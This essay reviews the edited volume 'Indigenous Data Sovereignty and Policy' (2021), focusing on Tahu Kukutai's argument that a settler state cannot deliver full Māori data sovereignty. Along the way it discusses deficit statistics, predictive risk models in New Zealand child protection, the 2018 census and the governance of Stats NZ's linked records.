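# Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Policy (2021) and Tahu Kukutai's part in it

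## The book and its shared argument about data and failed policy

*Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Policy* (2021) is a collection of fifteen chapters about the data that governments hold on Indigenous Peoples and who should control those data. Its editors are four Indigenous scholars: Maggie Walter, a sociologist at the University of Tasmania; Tahu Kukutai, a Māori demographer at the University of Waikato in New Zealand; Stephanie Russo Carroll, a public health researcher at the University of Arizona; and Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear, a social demographer at the University of California, Los Angeles. Routledge published the book online in October 2020, free to read, with a 2021 imprint date. The chapters cover Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, Mexico, Colombia, Sweden and the Basque Country. The contributors broadly agree that official data help produce failed policy and that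 Indigenous Peoples should control data about themselves, but they disagree about how much of that control a state can provide.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous Peoples to control the collection, access, analysis, interpretation, management, sharing and reuse of data about them, their lands and their cultures. "Data" here includes information, knowledge, specimens and belongings, digital or not, so a blood sample counts as well as a census table.

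Indigenous data governance means the decision-making arrangements that put this right into practice, and it has two parts. Governance of data is control over data that already exist, such as the power to decide who may use a tribe's health records. Data for governance is access to the data that an Indigenous nation needs to govern itself. A nation could have full control of a government dataset that contains nothing about the matters its leaders have to decide.

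These claims repeatedly rest on two documents. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, affirms a right to self-determination but is not legally binding on states. Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. In New Zealand, "the Crown" now means the state. The book's authors hold that Māori did not cede sovereignty in the treaty. Māori data sovereignty is the same right over data, which Māori base on Te Tiriti and their own concepts of authority.

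### From a Canberra workshop to a global alliance

First Nations in Canada had been asserting control over their health data since the 1990s, but the wider movement dates from a 2015 workshop in Canberra. Kukutai and John Taylor of the Australian National University then edited *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda* (2016), which the GovLab's *Updated and Expanded Selected Readings on Indigenous Data Sovereignty* describes as the foundational work in the field. Kukutai also helped found Te Mana Raraunga, the New Zealand network, in 2015. A United States network formed in 2016, and the Maiam nayri Wingara collective formed in Australia in 2017.

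Also in 2017, founders of the three networks and a collaborator working on Sami data set up an interest group within the Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing. The group is best known for the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They supplement the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE extends the focus from the properties of a dataset to the people in it and the purposes of those who use it.

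In 2019 eighteen leaders of the movement, from seven countries, met at Oñati in the Basque Country. In their communiqué they described UNDRIP as a necessary but insufficient foundation and asked for data laws designed by Indigenous Peoples. They left national work to the national networks and proposed a global alliance to advance shared aims. They also called for collective privacy law, because existing rules protect only individuals. Removing names from a dataset may protect each person in it but still expose a whole tribe to stigma. The meeting led to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which launched in September 2019 together with the CARE principles.

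All four editors of the 2021 book are founding members of the alliance, so the book is partly a work of advocacy. It is also part of New Zealand's record of Māori scholarship. Royal Society Te Apārangi, the national academy, features it in a series marking *Books of Mana* (2025), a project that adds thirty titles to an earlier selection of 150.

### Why policy keeps failing, on Walter and Carroll's account

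Walter and Carroll's opening chapter sets out the book's general argument. It covers Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States (the CANZUS countries), whose governments all support their Indigenous policies with similar statistics of disadvantage. Māori, for instance, make up about 17 percent of New Zealand's population and half of its prisoners. Walter and Carroll object to the choice of what to count and to what officials then do with the counts, though they do not dispute the numbers themselves.

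Walter and Carroll begin with how long policy has failed Indigenous people in Australia. They compare an 1858 colonial inquiry, which described the poverty of Aboriginal people living on the edges of towns, with the Australian Productivity Commission's 2016 report on Indigenous disadvantage, and find the two remarkably similar apart from the language. Critics tend to explain the failure in one of two ways. Some say that policy makers, who are mostly non-Indigenous, do not understand the people they make policy for, and that more Indigenous participation would help. Others say that Indigenous people have failed to take the opportunities on offer and need to show more individual responsibility.

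Walter and Carroll think neither explanation adequately accounts for a pattern that recurs in four countries. Their strongest example is child removal. In the twentieth century all four states took Indigenous children from their families to assimilate them, and official inquiries later documented the harm. Yet Māori children still make up 59 percent of children in state care in New Zealand, and Aboriginal children in Australia are ten times as likely as other children to live in out-of-home care.

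Walter and Carroll reject the participation explanation, although their own remedy is Indigenous control. The difference appears to be that they want control to start earlier than participation usually does. An Indigenous adviser on a school-attendance committee still has to work from the attendance figures, whereas Walter and Carroll want Indigenous people to decide whether attendance is the right thing to measure.

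For a theory of the failure they turn to the political scientist James Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that four conditions together produce the worst policy disasters:

- an administrative system that simplifies a society so that officials can read it, as a census does
- a "high-modernist" confidence that science and technical progress can redesign social life
- an authoritarian state, able and willing to force its designs through
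- a society too weak to resist

Simplification matters most to Walter and Carroll's argument, because the state leaves out of the record whatever does not interest it. They find high modernism in the old assimilation policies and in the current enthusiasm for big data and open data. The authoritarian condition is harder to apply to four democracies. Walter and Carroll reply that Indigenous Peoples have never had full access to democratic rights, citing the violent breakup of the Standing Rock pipeline protests in the United States and Australian rules restricting what welfare recipients in Aboriginal communities may buy. These are instances of coercion, but very different from the regimes Scott mainly had in mind. The claim that Indigenous Peoples lack the capacity to resist is also somewhat at odds with a book about their organised resistance.

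Walter and Carroll use the term "fracasomania" to explain why governments do not learn. The economist Albert Hirschman coined it from the Spanish word for failure. He had worked on economic policy in Colombia in the 1950s and noticed that officials expected their schemes to fail and took comfort in at least doing something. Outsiders diagnosed the problem, nobody built up knowledge of it, and after each failure officials quickly changed course without studying what had gone wrong.

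Australian school attendance is the chapter's main example. In 2018 the attendance rate was 82 percent for Indigenous children and 93 percent for other children. The government had added a target for closing this gap to its national Indigenous policy framework in 2014, and had sent attendance officers, whom the press called truancy officers, into Aboriginal communities in five states and territories. Reports had already connected low attendance with poor teaching, bad relations between schools and families, and missing services, but the main response was to pressure parents and children. Attendance did not improve over the next five years. Nobody seemed surprised, and officials looked forward to a coming policy review as a chance to redouble their efforts.

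Walter calls the statistics behind such policies "5D data" because they cover only difference, disparity, disadvantage, dysfunction and deprivation. A typical table compares an Indigenous average with a non-Indigenous one, which makes the shortfall look like a trait of the Indigenous population. Walter and Carroll think this suits the state, because a government that presents Indigenous Peoples as needy can appear as their helper instead of as a beneficiary of their dispossession, and can discuss their needs instead of their rights. National averages also hide the differences among the many peoples that officials group under labels such as "Aboriginal".

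Governments now ask what data they need to deal with their Indigenous populations. Walter and Carroll propose asking instead what data Indigenous Peoples need for their own priorities. Indigenous leaders would decide what to collect, in what detail, who may see it and what counts as success. Walter and Carroll doubt that more technology will help by itself. They say linking several sets of deficit data gives "a bigger ball of data", which is not necessarily more informative.

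### An algorithm that leaves out ethnicity

Predictive risk modelling is the chapter's main example of the newer high modernism. Such a model identifies characteristics in old records that were associated with a later event, weights each one, and uses the weights to estimate how likely the event is for a new person. Walter and Carroll report that a New Zealand study of child maltreatment excluded ethnicity but that Māori children were still far more likely to feature in its results. They attribute this to Māori children living more often in poor areas with few services.

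The study they cite only partly supports them. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013), in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, linked welfare and child-protection records for 57,986 children born between 2003 and 2006. They constructed 224 possible predictors, such as the caregiver's age, time on unemployment benefit and history of abuse in childhood. A statistical procedure, run on 70 percent of the data, kept 132 of them. The resulting score estimated the chance that a social worker would substantiate maltreatment of the child by age five, and the team checked it on the remaining 30 percent of the data. Given one record that led to such a finding and one that did not, the model gave the first a higher score about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In the tenth with the highest scores, 47.8 percent of children had a finding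 by age five, compared with 1.7 percent in the tenth with the lowest.

The team left ethnicity out because of concerns about racial stereotyping, and reported that it had very little influence on the model's performance. The article contains no results for Māori children, so it cannot support the conclusion Walter and Carroll draw from it. Their explanation also does not match the model, whose predictors described families and their dealings with agencies. *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012), a fuller account of the same work, recommended adding neighbourhood data to improve the model.

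Their claim about Māori children is nevertheless correct, and better evidence for it existed. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), a study for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, covers a later model that would score nearly all newborns, again without ethnicity as a predictor. Its figures for children born in 2007 whose ethnicity was on record are these:

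| | All children | Children with a maltreatment finding by age two | The 3,000 highest risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 28.4% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Non-Māori | 71.6% | 39.1% | 30.8% |

Based on these shares, a Māori child was about four times as likely as a non-Māori child to have a finding of maltreatment, and between five and six times as likely to have one of the highest scores. Most of the disparity in scores was already in the records, and the model widened it.

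It could do so because other predictors stood in for ethnicity. The strongest included contact between the family's earlier children and child-protection services, the caregiver's time on benefits, and the caregiver's own contact with those services as a child. The ministry's researchers noted that Māori are over-represented in deprived communities, against a background of colonisation, rapid urbanisation and job losses. That history shows up throughout the administrative record. For example, a baby's score goes up if the mother had contact with child-protection services as a child. Location was also a useful predictor, so Walter and Carroll's explanation fits this model better than it fits the study they cited.

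The ministry's researchers also tested adding ethnicity back in as a remedy. They built one model for Māori children and another for everyone else, then selected the highest-scoring children from each group in proportion to its share of known maltreatment. The proportion of selected children who had a finding of maltreatment by age five fell only slightly, from 30.7 to 30.1 percent. But this method could only bring the scores into line with the official record, and the researchers said they did not know whether that record reflected the true distribution of maltreatment. Closer surveillance of Māori families could lead to more findings, which would raise scores and bring more surveillance.

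They had reason to be careful about the record. Findings of emotional abuse rose when police began to notify child-protection services about every child present at a family-violence incident, then appeared to level off after another change of procedure in 2010. Neither shift necessarily reflects a change in how parents treated their children, which illustrates Walter and Carroll's point that data depend on the people who make them.

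The proposal was to offer families support, and Vaithianathan and colleagues advised against using a score to justify compulsory intervention. A child whom nobody identifies may miss out on help. But a high score carries a stigma, and in the ministry's illustration 69 percent of the children referred would have had no substantiated finding by age five. Whether a referral helps or burdens a family depends a good deal on what the agency does next and whether the family can safely refuse.

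Walter and Carroll also discuss a second algorithm, Roc*Roi, which scores offenders' risk of reoffending from thirty personal variables. Ethnicity is not one of them, but Walter and Carroll say that so many of the variables correlate strongly with being Māori that adding it would be superfluous. This is plausible, given what happened with the maltreatment model, but they do not break down the scores by ethnicity, so the size of the effect is unclear.

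### Do deficit data cause failed policy?

Walter and Carroll show that deficit data and failed policy have long gone together in four countries, but they don't show that the data cause the failure. The four countries also share a history of British colonisation and a lasting imbalance of power, which could have produced both the data and the failed policy. Walter and Carroll supply much of this rival explanation themselves when they argue that governments have a stake in seeing Indigenous Peoples as needy. If that stake drives policy, new statistics would not remove the cause. The chapter includes no comparison that could separate the two explanations, such as one of policy in the same place before and after an Indigenous nation took charge of the data.

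An attendance rate records absence but not the reasons for it, which encourages officials to think of truancy. But reports on teaching and on relations with families already existed, and the government chose attendance officers anyway. This looks more like a problem of who holds power over policy than of what the data contain.

Another difficulty is that the evidence of policy failure is itself 5D data. Without the figures of 82 and 93 percent, nobody could show that the attendance policy had not worked. An Indigenous government that controlled its own statistics would presumably still count prisoners and absent pupils, along with much that no one counts now.

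A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend, namely that deficit data make failure easier to repeat because they narrow what officials consider and present the population as at fault. Walter and Carroll come close to this version when they call the data the "support system" of failed schemes. The maltreatment model shows how this could happen, since the state's past interventions feed into its predictions about the next generation.

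Jeffrey Burnette of the Rochester Institute of Technology praised a related strength in a *NAIS Journal* review quoted on the publisher's page for the book. Burnette thought the book helped to dislodge the belief that data merely record objective facts by showing repeatedly that taking data from Indigenous Peoples continues the colonial extraction of their resources. This praise is for the book's account of how data are produced and whose needs they meet, and the evidence for that account is much stronger than the evidence that the data make policy fail.

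## Kukutai's argument that the state cannot deliver full data sovereignty

Walter and Carroll want Indigenous Peoples to decide what data to collect and who may use them, but they say little about whether a government could hand over that power. In the book's second chapter, "Pushing the space", Kukutai and Donna Cormack, a Māori health researcher at the universities of Auckland and Otago, argue that the New Zealand state cannot fully do so. They think complete data sovereignty requires more Indigenous power than a settler state allows. They see little prospect of change as long as the Crown regards itself as the sole source of sovereignty, however interested officials are in the idea. Their criticism covers laws and spending priorities, which they count as policy, as well as weak voluntary guidelines.

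### Authority that does not come from the state

The argument depends on the legal scholar Valmaine Toki's distinction between self-determination and tino rangatiratanga, which Kukutai and Cormack translate as "absolute chiefly authority". In international law, self-determination exists under the sovereignty of states, so the New Zealand government can accept or refuse a Māori claim to it. Māori already hold tino rangatiratanga, whether or not the state recognises it, so a government can obstruct this authority but cannot grant it.

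In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of Te Tiriti, agreed that Māori had not ceded sovereignty in 1840, but its finding does not bind the government. Kukutai and Cormack also draw on mana motuhake, or Māori autonomy, which the Māori lawyer Moana Jackson connected with the desire to make one's own decisions in one's own land.

Te Mana Raraunga, the network Kukutai helped found, applies these ideas to data. In its principles, the network asserts Māori control over Māori data, a say in where and on whose servers those data are stored, and a right to the data Māori need to govern themselves. Māori would therefore exercise authority by controlling their data and could use the data to extend that authority.

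### Data colonialism and the appearance of action

Kukutai and Cormack argue that present-day data practices continue colonial extraction and control, which they call data colonialism. Officials and companies call data a resource, which encourages them to think of it as free for the taking. On this view, paying people for their data would not solve the problem, because it would extend the market without changing its extractive logic. The comparison with land is loose in one respect, because copying a record does not deprive anyone of it the way confiscating a farm does. However, the people in the record may well lose control over its use.

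The comparison is closer for surveillance. Between 2008 and 2017 a government led by the National Party pursued "social investment", which used linked records and risk profiles to direct spending. Kukutai and Cormack see in it an old assumption that Māori need watching. *Indigenous Peoples, Data, and the Coloniality of Surveillance* (Cormack and Kukutai, 2022) later gave this claim more historical support. It describes how colonial officials tracked the numbers of "half-caste" and "full-blood" Māori as a measure of assimilation. Many tribes suspected that the census would lead to taxation, conscription or the loss of land. Its modern examples include the Young Parent Payment, a benefit for parents aged 16 to 19 whose recipients face monitoring that most other beneficiaries do not. Māori women account for more than half of teenage pregnancies, so the monitoring falls heavily on them even though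 the rules apply to everyone.

Kukutai and Cormack say the hardest problem for Māori data sovereignty is a state that appears to act while doing nothing. The state can do this through containment, which means limiting a Māori initiative by bringing it under state control. Their example is the kōhanga reo, or Māori-language preschools, which Māori mothers and grandmothers set up and paid for in the early 1980s. Reforms in the late 1980s brought the preschools under state funding and accountability rules. By 1994 there were more than 800 preschools, and enrolments began to fall soon afterwards.

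The example is less clear than Kukutai and Cormack suggest. They quote the Waitangi Tribunal's view that government failed to give the movement enough "oxygen and support", but this is a complaint about neglect rather than the control that containment involves. An agency can impose its rules and also underfund the service, but Kukutai and Cormack do not show that the rules caused the decline.

The other way to appear to act is what the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed calls "non-performativity", in which an institution announces a commitment to equity or anti-racism and the announcement replaces the promised action. Kukutai and Cormack apply the term to He Korowai Oranga, the Ministry of Health's Māori health strategy. Māori health experts had a large part in the strategy, and Kukutai and Cormack think it is an excellent document, but they find that poor care and institutional racism are as much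 of a problem as ever. This outcome fits Ahmed's description, but it would also fit a sincere strategy that lacked money or met resistance in hospitals, and Kukutai and Cormack do not try to determine which explanation is right.

### The 2018 census and the decisions Māori did not make

Their most detailed evidence comes from the 2018 census. Stats NZ had decided to collect most answers online, and posted out access codes instead of delivering paper forms to every household. It hired too few field staff and printed only 4,800 bilingual packs. Response rates fell for everyone, but much further for Māori, according to Stats NZ's *Initial Report of the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel*, published in September 2019:

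| Response rate | 2006 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori, individual form returned | 93.1% | 88.5% | 68.2% |
| Māori, including people listed only on a household form | 93.7% | 89.7% | 74.3% |
| Whole population, individual form returned | 94.5% | 92.2% | 83.3% |
| Whole population, including people listed only on a household form | 95.1% | 93.2% | 87.5% |

Te Mana Raraunga warned in July 2018 that the Māori rate might be as low as 80 percent, but the actual rate was lower.

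Stats NZ filled the gaps from other government records, mainly through the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), its database of linked records. It added about 525,000 people who had not appeared on any census form. For people who had returned incomplete answers, it copied the missing details from older records or from the answers of similar respondents. In the count of people of Māori descent used to draw electorates, only 70 percent of the answers came from 2018 forms. Another 15 percent came from the 2013 census and 6 percent from birth records, and Stats NZ estimated the rest.

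Kukutai and Cormack both sat on Stats NZ's eight-member panel that reviewed this work, so their chapter cites a report they helped to write. The panel, which also included a former head of Stats NZ, endorsed the statistical methods and found that the census, once repaired, had probably missed fewer Māori than other recent censuses. Te Mana Raraunga (2019) also accepted the national figures for Māori ethnicity.

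The panel's objection was about authority. Māori were among the people most affected by the new method, but Stats NZ did not inform or consult them before adopting it. The panel also could not establish whether the agencies that first collected the records had made promises that ruled out this use.

Stats NZ could not repair the iwi data because the Ministry of Education was the only agency that regularly recorded iwi, and people's answers change too much between censuses to reuse those from 2013. Stats NZ published no official iwi counts, and the panel concluded that it had failed to meet its Treaty obligations. Liz MacPherson, then its head, told Te Ao Māori News that she deeply regretted the low response and that Stats NZ should have done much better. The panel also warned, in Stats NZ's *Final report of the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel* (2020), that an apparent jump in the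 number of speakers of Māori since 2013 was an artefact of the repairs.

The linked records also show how a government can give Māori a real say and still keep the most important decision. Around the time of the repairs, Stats NZ undertook to trial Ngā Tikanga Paihere, a framework of Māori principles for deciding which researchers could use linked data and how. But researchers apply only after officials have joined the records, and Stats NZ kept the decision to join them. It relied on laws that let agencies share personal records for statistics and research without each person's consent. A Māori adviser could object to a proposed study of Māori prisoners, but had no say over whether prison records went into the database. In Kukutai and Cormack's view, this limited Māori authority to decisions about access.

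They also cite Stats NZ's draft Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments on how agencies use algorithms. Stats NZ had promised to uphold Te Tiriti and to design the governance of government data jointly with Māori, but the draft did not mention Te Tiriti. It offered only to "embed a Te Ao Māori perspective", meaning a perspective from the Māori world. This example was soon out of date, because the final charter of July 2020 did refer to the Treaty.

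The other example is the Department of Internal Affairs' proposal to store all government data overseas, with no Māori governance in place, while it was promoting digital inclusion as a route to full citizenship. Until 2017 the government restricted agencies from sending identifiable health information abroad. The proposal affects jurisdiction because a foreign court or government may be able to access data on a foreign server, and Māori had no part in weighing that risk.

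### Why they would still work with the state

Kukutai and Cormack add two caveats to their thesis. They think Māori governance of government-held data is worth having, even though it is a limited form of sovereignty. If carefully designed and backed by legal powers, it could prevent some harms and make Māori interests harder to overlook, but they worry that the state will adopt only voluntary principles. They also think policy can help Māori build and run their own data systems, provided the government pays for them and gives up some of its control.

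This puts them at odds with writers they otherwise admire. Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist in Canada, argues that Indigenous Peoples risk reproducing colonial power when they seek recognition from the state, and that they should turn instead to their own practices of freedom. Jackson considered it a colonising idea to presume that Māori could exercise self-determination within the systems colonisation had favoured.

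Kukutai and Cormack reply that turning away could do serious harm. Government data systems already reach far into the daily lives of Māori families, and agencies are applying algorithms to the data whether or not Māori take part, so a family that ignores a ministry can still be given a risk score. This answers Coulthard and Jackson on the consequences of withdrawal but concedes much of their principle, since Kukutai and Cormack are not convinced that even the strongest governance within the state would amount to real sovereignty. They end the chapter by praising a "politics of refusal", but do not say when Māori should refuse and when they should work with the state.

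### Collective privacy and a distributed system

Their first proposal is collective privacy, the protection for whole groups that the leaders at Oñati also asked for. Kukutai and Cormack would base it on tikanga, the Māori principles of right conduct, which already include rules for guarding and sharing a group's knowledge. They doubted that the government's reviews of statistics and privacy law would recognise these ideas, so they suggested starting with data that Māori already control, such as tribal registers. Some First Nations in Canada have passed their own privacy laws. The difficult case is when a member wants to share information that the group wants to protect, or the reverse. Kukutai and Cormack say a tikanga-based approach could resolve such tensions, but they do not explain how.

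Kukutai and Cormack also propose a distributed data system, in which whānau, hapū and iwi would hold data instead of a single central authority. They compare it with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's proposal that countries keep data on domestic servers and charge companies such as Facebook for using the data. Both plans would move control closer to the people the data describe, though Kukutai and Cormack note that nationalising data, as Couldry and Mejias propose, would let a form of extraction continue.

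Kukutai and Cormack only sketch the system, and they say they do not mean to prescribe a vision. They leave open how an iwi would obtain the health and tax records that only the state collects, and what would happen when a hapū disagreed with its iwi. Funding is a harder problem, because the kōhanga reo were Māori-run institutions that accepted government money, and Kukutai and Cormack present the result as containment. They do not explain how state-funded iwi data systems would avoid the same result.

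### Who belongs to Waikato-Tainui?

The case for iwi-run data is clearest in a basic population count. In *Tallying Tribes*, Walling, Small-Rodriguez and Kukutai compared census data on Waikato-Tainui, a large North Island tribal group, with the tribe's own register. The tribe had settled its claim over confiscated land with the Crown in 1995 and needed to know whom it was serving.

The census relies on self-identification. In 2006 people of Māori descent could write in up to five iwi without knowing their ancestry in detail. To join the register, a person has to set out their whakapapa, or genealogy, and name a hapū and a marae (a communal meeting place and the families belonging to it). A tribal elder or board member must then endorse the application.

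The two sources also differ in whom they count as members of the tribe. The settlement covers 33 hapū, but Stats NZ coded seven of them to other iwi or to an undefined regional group. It also counted some people as Waikato because they had written the name of a place in the tribe's territory, such as Kāwhia, although this does not establish descent. A check of the register also found 3,682 duplicate, invalid or outdated records, about 6 percent of the total.

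That percentage implies a register of roughly 60,000 people, but the 2006 census counted only 33,429 as Waikato. The comparison is rough because the census covers only New Zealand residents, but a tribe planning scholarships would budget very differently depending on which figure it used.

Census counts of iwi are also unstable. *Iwi Sex Ratios in the New Zealand Population Census* (Kukutai and Rarere 2017) reports that the count for Waikato rose by 50 percent between 1996 and 2001, then fell by 7 percent over the next five years. Births and deaths cannot explain changes this large. In 2013 there were only 89 men for every 100 women among people who named an iwi, although more Māori boys than girls are born. Kukutai and Rarere think women are more likely to identify with an iwi, partly because of their role in sustaining family and tribal culture. The census therefore largely measures who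 claims an affiliation at the time.

Kukutai and Cormack write that, from an iwi point of view, the true population is everyone descended from the founding ancestor, including people who do not know they are descendants. Neither source captures that population. They conclude that state systems are neither able to count such collectives nor appropriate for the task.

The example supports the point about appropriateness better than the one about capability. An iwi has a much stronger claim than Stats NZ to decide what membership means. But a register misses descendants who never enrol, and Kukutai and Rarere acknowledge that many iwi lack the resources to produce their own statistics and depend heavily on the census. Kukutai, with Walling and colleagues, had earlier recommended a more modest remedy, adding a question about tribal registration to the census form. This would have given iwi more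 useful figures while leaving control with Stats NZ.

### Does the thesis follow from the evidence?

Even if Stats NZ had counted every iwi perfectly in 2018 and given a Māori board a veto over every decision about linking data, Kukutai and Cormack would presumably still deny that Māori had full data sovereignty. The board's power would come from the Crown, and a later parliament could abolish it. Tino rangatiratanga does not come from the Crown. If full data sovereignty means control of that kind, a state that claims to be the only source of authority cannot deliver it, however well it behaves. The thesis therefore follows mainly from this definition, together with a fact about New Zealand's constitution.

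Kukutai's argument is worth stating because agencies interested in Māori data sovereignty may believe they can supply it. But the census, the charter and the offshore storage proposal are evidence for a different claim, that the state tends to keep important decisions to itself even after promising partnership. That claim could turn out to be false in future, and the evidence for it is uneven. Much of what went wrong in the census was poor management, which could also affect a census run by iwi. Stats NZ's decisions to link records without asking Māori are better evidence, since it could have consulted them.

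Later events also suggest that the same state can do better. 1News' *'We are an iwi of young people'* (2024) reported that official iwi counts returned in September 2024, for the first time in ten years. Kirikowhai Mikaere of the Māori data organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga told Te Ao Māori News (2024) that Māori participation in decision-making had helped. Kukutai and Cormack could accept all of this as the limited sovereignty described in their first caveat.

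Their wording leaves some doubt about whether they think the obstacle is permanent. They write that full data sovereignty "cannot be realized" within the settler state, but also that the power it requires "does not currently exist" there. If they mean only that the power is missing now, a new constitution that recognised Māori authority alongside the Crown's could remove the obstacle, and their argument would be against the present constitution.

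### The editors' conclusion

In the book's last chapter, Walter, Kukutai and the two other editors draw the collection together and call for a change of paradigm, a term they borrow from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. They say that lasting change requires governments to share power with Indigenous communities. Their example is the Covid-19 pandemic, which was under way as they wrote. Governments imposed uniform policies from the centre, while Indigenous communities set up checkpoints and delivered care packages without timely or accurate official data. The editors acknowledge that some contributors think data sovereignty is possible only where Indigenous sovereignty comes first, but they say all the contributors agree that doing nothing is untenable.

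Their practical recommendations are fairly modest. They want organisations that hold Indigenous data to apply the CARE principles alongside FAIR, using tools such as tribal research review boards, access protocols and metadata that records where the data came from.

They also report a success in changing the classification that Australia and New Zealand use for research statistics. It had placed Indigenous research in narrow six-digit categories within fields such as health, but agencies published figures only for the broader two- and four-digit levels, so nobody could say how much Indigenous research the two countries funded. After Te Mana Raraunga and its Australian counterpart lobbied for change, the 2020 revision gave Indigenous research its own two-digit division.

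The editors recommend that tribal governments collect their own data. The Ho-Chunk Nation and Laguna Pueblo in the United States have run their own censuses, and the Northern Cheyenne Nation has projected its future population under different citizenship rules. Many tribes require citizens to have one-quarter tribal ancestry. Where members often marry outsiders, such a rule can shrink a nation within a few generations, so the projections are relevant to the nation's own decision about its citizenship rules.

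The chapter is more hopeful in tone than "Pushing the space". The editors list Kukutai and Cormack's chapter among their positive examples, as an account of how data sovereignty contributes to Māori self-determination, but leave out its thesis. The successes the editors describe are still compatible with that thesis. The new research code makes Indigenous research visible in a system that governments still run, which is the kind of limited gain Kukutai and Cormack allow for. The tribal censuses come closer to full data sovereignty, but the tribes did the counting themselves.

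## The case for change from inside government, and New Zealand's record since

In the book's fifth chapter, "Indigenous data and policy in Aotearoa New Zealand", Andrew Sporle, Maui Hudson and Kiri West cover many of the same agencies as "Pushing the space" but are much more hopeful about them. They argue that Māori data sovereignty became part of standard policy discussion within five years of the first New Zealand meeting on it. Very little official policy mentioned it at that point, but on their account researchers and data staff had changed how they worked without waiting for new rules, and policy was only starting to follow. They expected the idea to stay in government permanently, and thought the debate had already moved from whether to accept it to how to carry it out.

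### Linked records and two kinds of licence

Much of the pressure for change came from the IDI, Stats NZ's database of linked records. It began as a technical exercise in joining agencies' files. When Sporle and colleagues wrote, it held more than 60 datasets from government agencies, non-government organisations and Stats NZ's own surveys and censuses. Researchers can follow an unnamed person across datasets, for instance from school to hospital to the tax system.

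Governments value the IDI because researchers can use it to answer questions they couldn't answer from any single agency's records. RNZ's *Stats NZ* (2025) lists studies of how late diagnosis of prostate cancer affects men's pay and how time off to raise children affects women's pay. The Treasury also uses the IDI to model changes to tax and welfare.

Since the law did not require each person's consent, officials instead sought a "social licence", the trust citizens give a state that they expect to act in their interests. An advisory group consulted communities to find the limits of that licence. Te Mana Raraunga argued that Māori data also needed a "cultural licence", which depends on the Treaty relationship between the Crown and iwi. If 80 percent of New Zealanders accepted the linking of prison and health records but every iwi objected, officials could claim a social licence without a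 cultural one.

### How Māori advocates divided the work

Two groups did most of the persuading. Te Mana Raraunga is a network with a volunteer executive and free membership, and many of its members are researchers. The Data Iwi Leaders Group is a committee of tribal chairs within the Iwi Chairs Forum, so it has a political mandate that a network of experts lacks. The two groups divided the work into mana (governance) and mahi (operations). Tribal leaders dealt with ministers, while Te Mana Raraunga and the leaders' technical advisers dealt with agency staff.

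Te Mana Raraunga supplied the concepts, including six principles that cover authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Advocates also described data as a potential taonga, or treasured possession, because the second article of Te Tiriti obliges the Crown to protect taonga. The case for treating a dataset as taonga is stronger if it comes from a significant Māori source, could support Māori aspirations or has several uses.

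The network's advice was soon put to practical use. A group of Auckland health providers was setting up a shared patient database, and a Māori provider among them wanted to know whether the data-sharing agreement was consistent with Indigenous data sovereignty. The evaluation of the agreement produced an audit tool that other organisations could use. It covers, for example, whether an organisation records iwi affiliation and whether Māori help settle disputes over data.

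The tribal leaders' main achievement was an agreement with Stats NZ after the 2018 census failed to produce usable iwi data. According to Stats NZ's *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021), the two sides signed it on 30 October 2019 and promised each other "equal explanatory power", meaning that each accepts the other's knowledge and world view as equally valid in decisions made under the relationship. Their work programme included fixing the gaps in iwi data and jointly designing Māori data governance for the whole of government. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) extended the arrangement to a second agency in June 2021. Accepting both views as equally valid does not give each side an equal vote, and by law the Government Statistician, who heads Stats NZ, makes the decisions about official statistics.

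### What the advocates obtained

In the clearest case of advocates stopping something, Te Mana Raraunga used its direct contact with the Government Statistician to obtain a temporary moratorium on approving IDI access for researchers based overseas. No statute required the moratorium. It shows how much a good relationship with one official can achieve, though a successor could presumably have lifted it just as easily.

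The Ministry of Social Development went further, at least in its plans for a pilot project in which community organisations would choose their own measures of local wellbeing, hold data from several sources and control the results. The existing regional measures covered only deprivation, so the plan was close to what Walter and Carroll had asked for. Change was fastest in research. Māori researchers wrote data sovereignty into their funding applications, funders paid for the projects, and ministries then adopted similar terms for their own research.

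Much of the chapter's other evidence is weaker. It includes a long list of workshops, talks and agency briefings, such as a Treasury seminar in 2016. These show that officials had heard of Māori data sovereignty, but give little evidence of who controlled any data afterwards. Sporle and colleagues acknowledge that work with officials usually brings narrow, incremental change, and that systemic change depends on Māori and the Crown governing data in partnership. Their position is closer to Kukutai and Cormack's than the chapter's tone suggests, although Sporle and colleagues think such a partnership is realistic.

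### Scoring a request to use linked data

Ngā Tikanga Paihere, the framework for researchers' requests to use the IDI, is the most developed example of changed practice. Hudson designed it with Stats NZ in 2018, so the chapter partly describes one author's own work. Stats NZ already applied the "Five Safes", a standard set of tests for access to confidential data, and the framework attaches two Māori concepts to each test.

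The table applies it to an invented request from a university team that wants to link hospital and public-housing records to study asthma among Māori children in one rural district. The scores, also invented, use the draft scale in slides by Hudson (2019), which allotted four points to the people and six to the project.

| Existing test | Māori concepts | Illustrative request |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Pūkenga (expertise), whakapapa (relationships) | Experienced in Māori health research: 2 out of 2. No ties with local iwi: 0 out of 2 |
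| Safe projects | Pono (accountability), tika (value) | One letter of support, but no plan to report back: 1 out of 3. Results could direct repairs to damp houses: 3 out of 3 |
| Safe settings | Wānanga (institutions), kaitiaki (guardianship) | The university has a policy on Māori data, but nobody from the district helps oversee the study |
| Safe data | Wairua (community good), mauri (change from original purpose) | Families want better housing, but gave their details to get treatment |
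| Safe outputs | Noa (benefit and openness), tapu (sensitivity) | Clinics will receive the findings, but the district is small enough for people to recognise a family |

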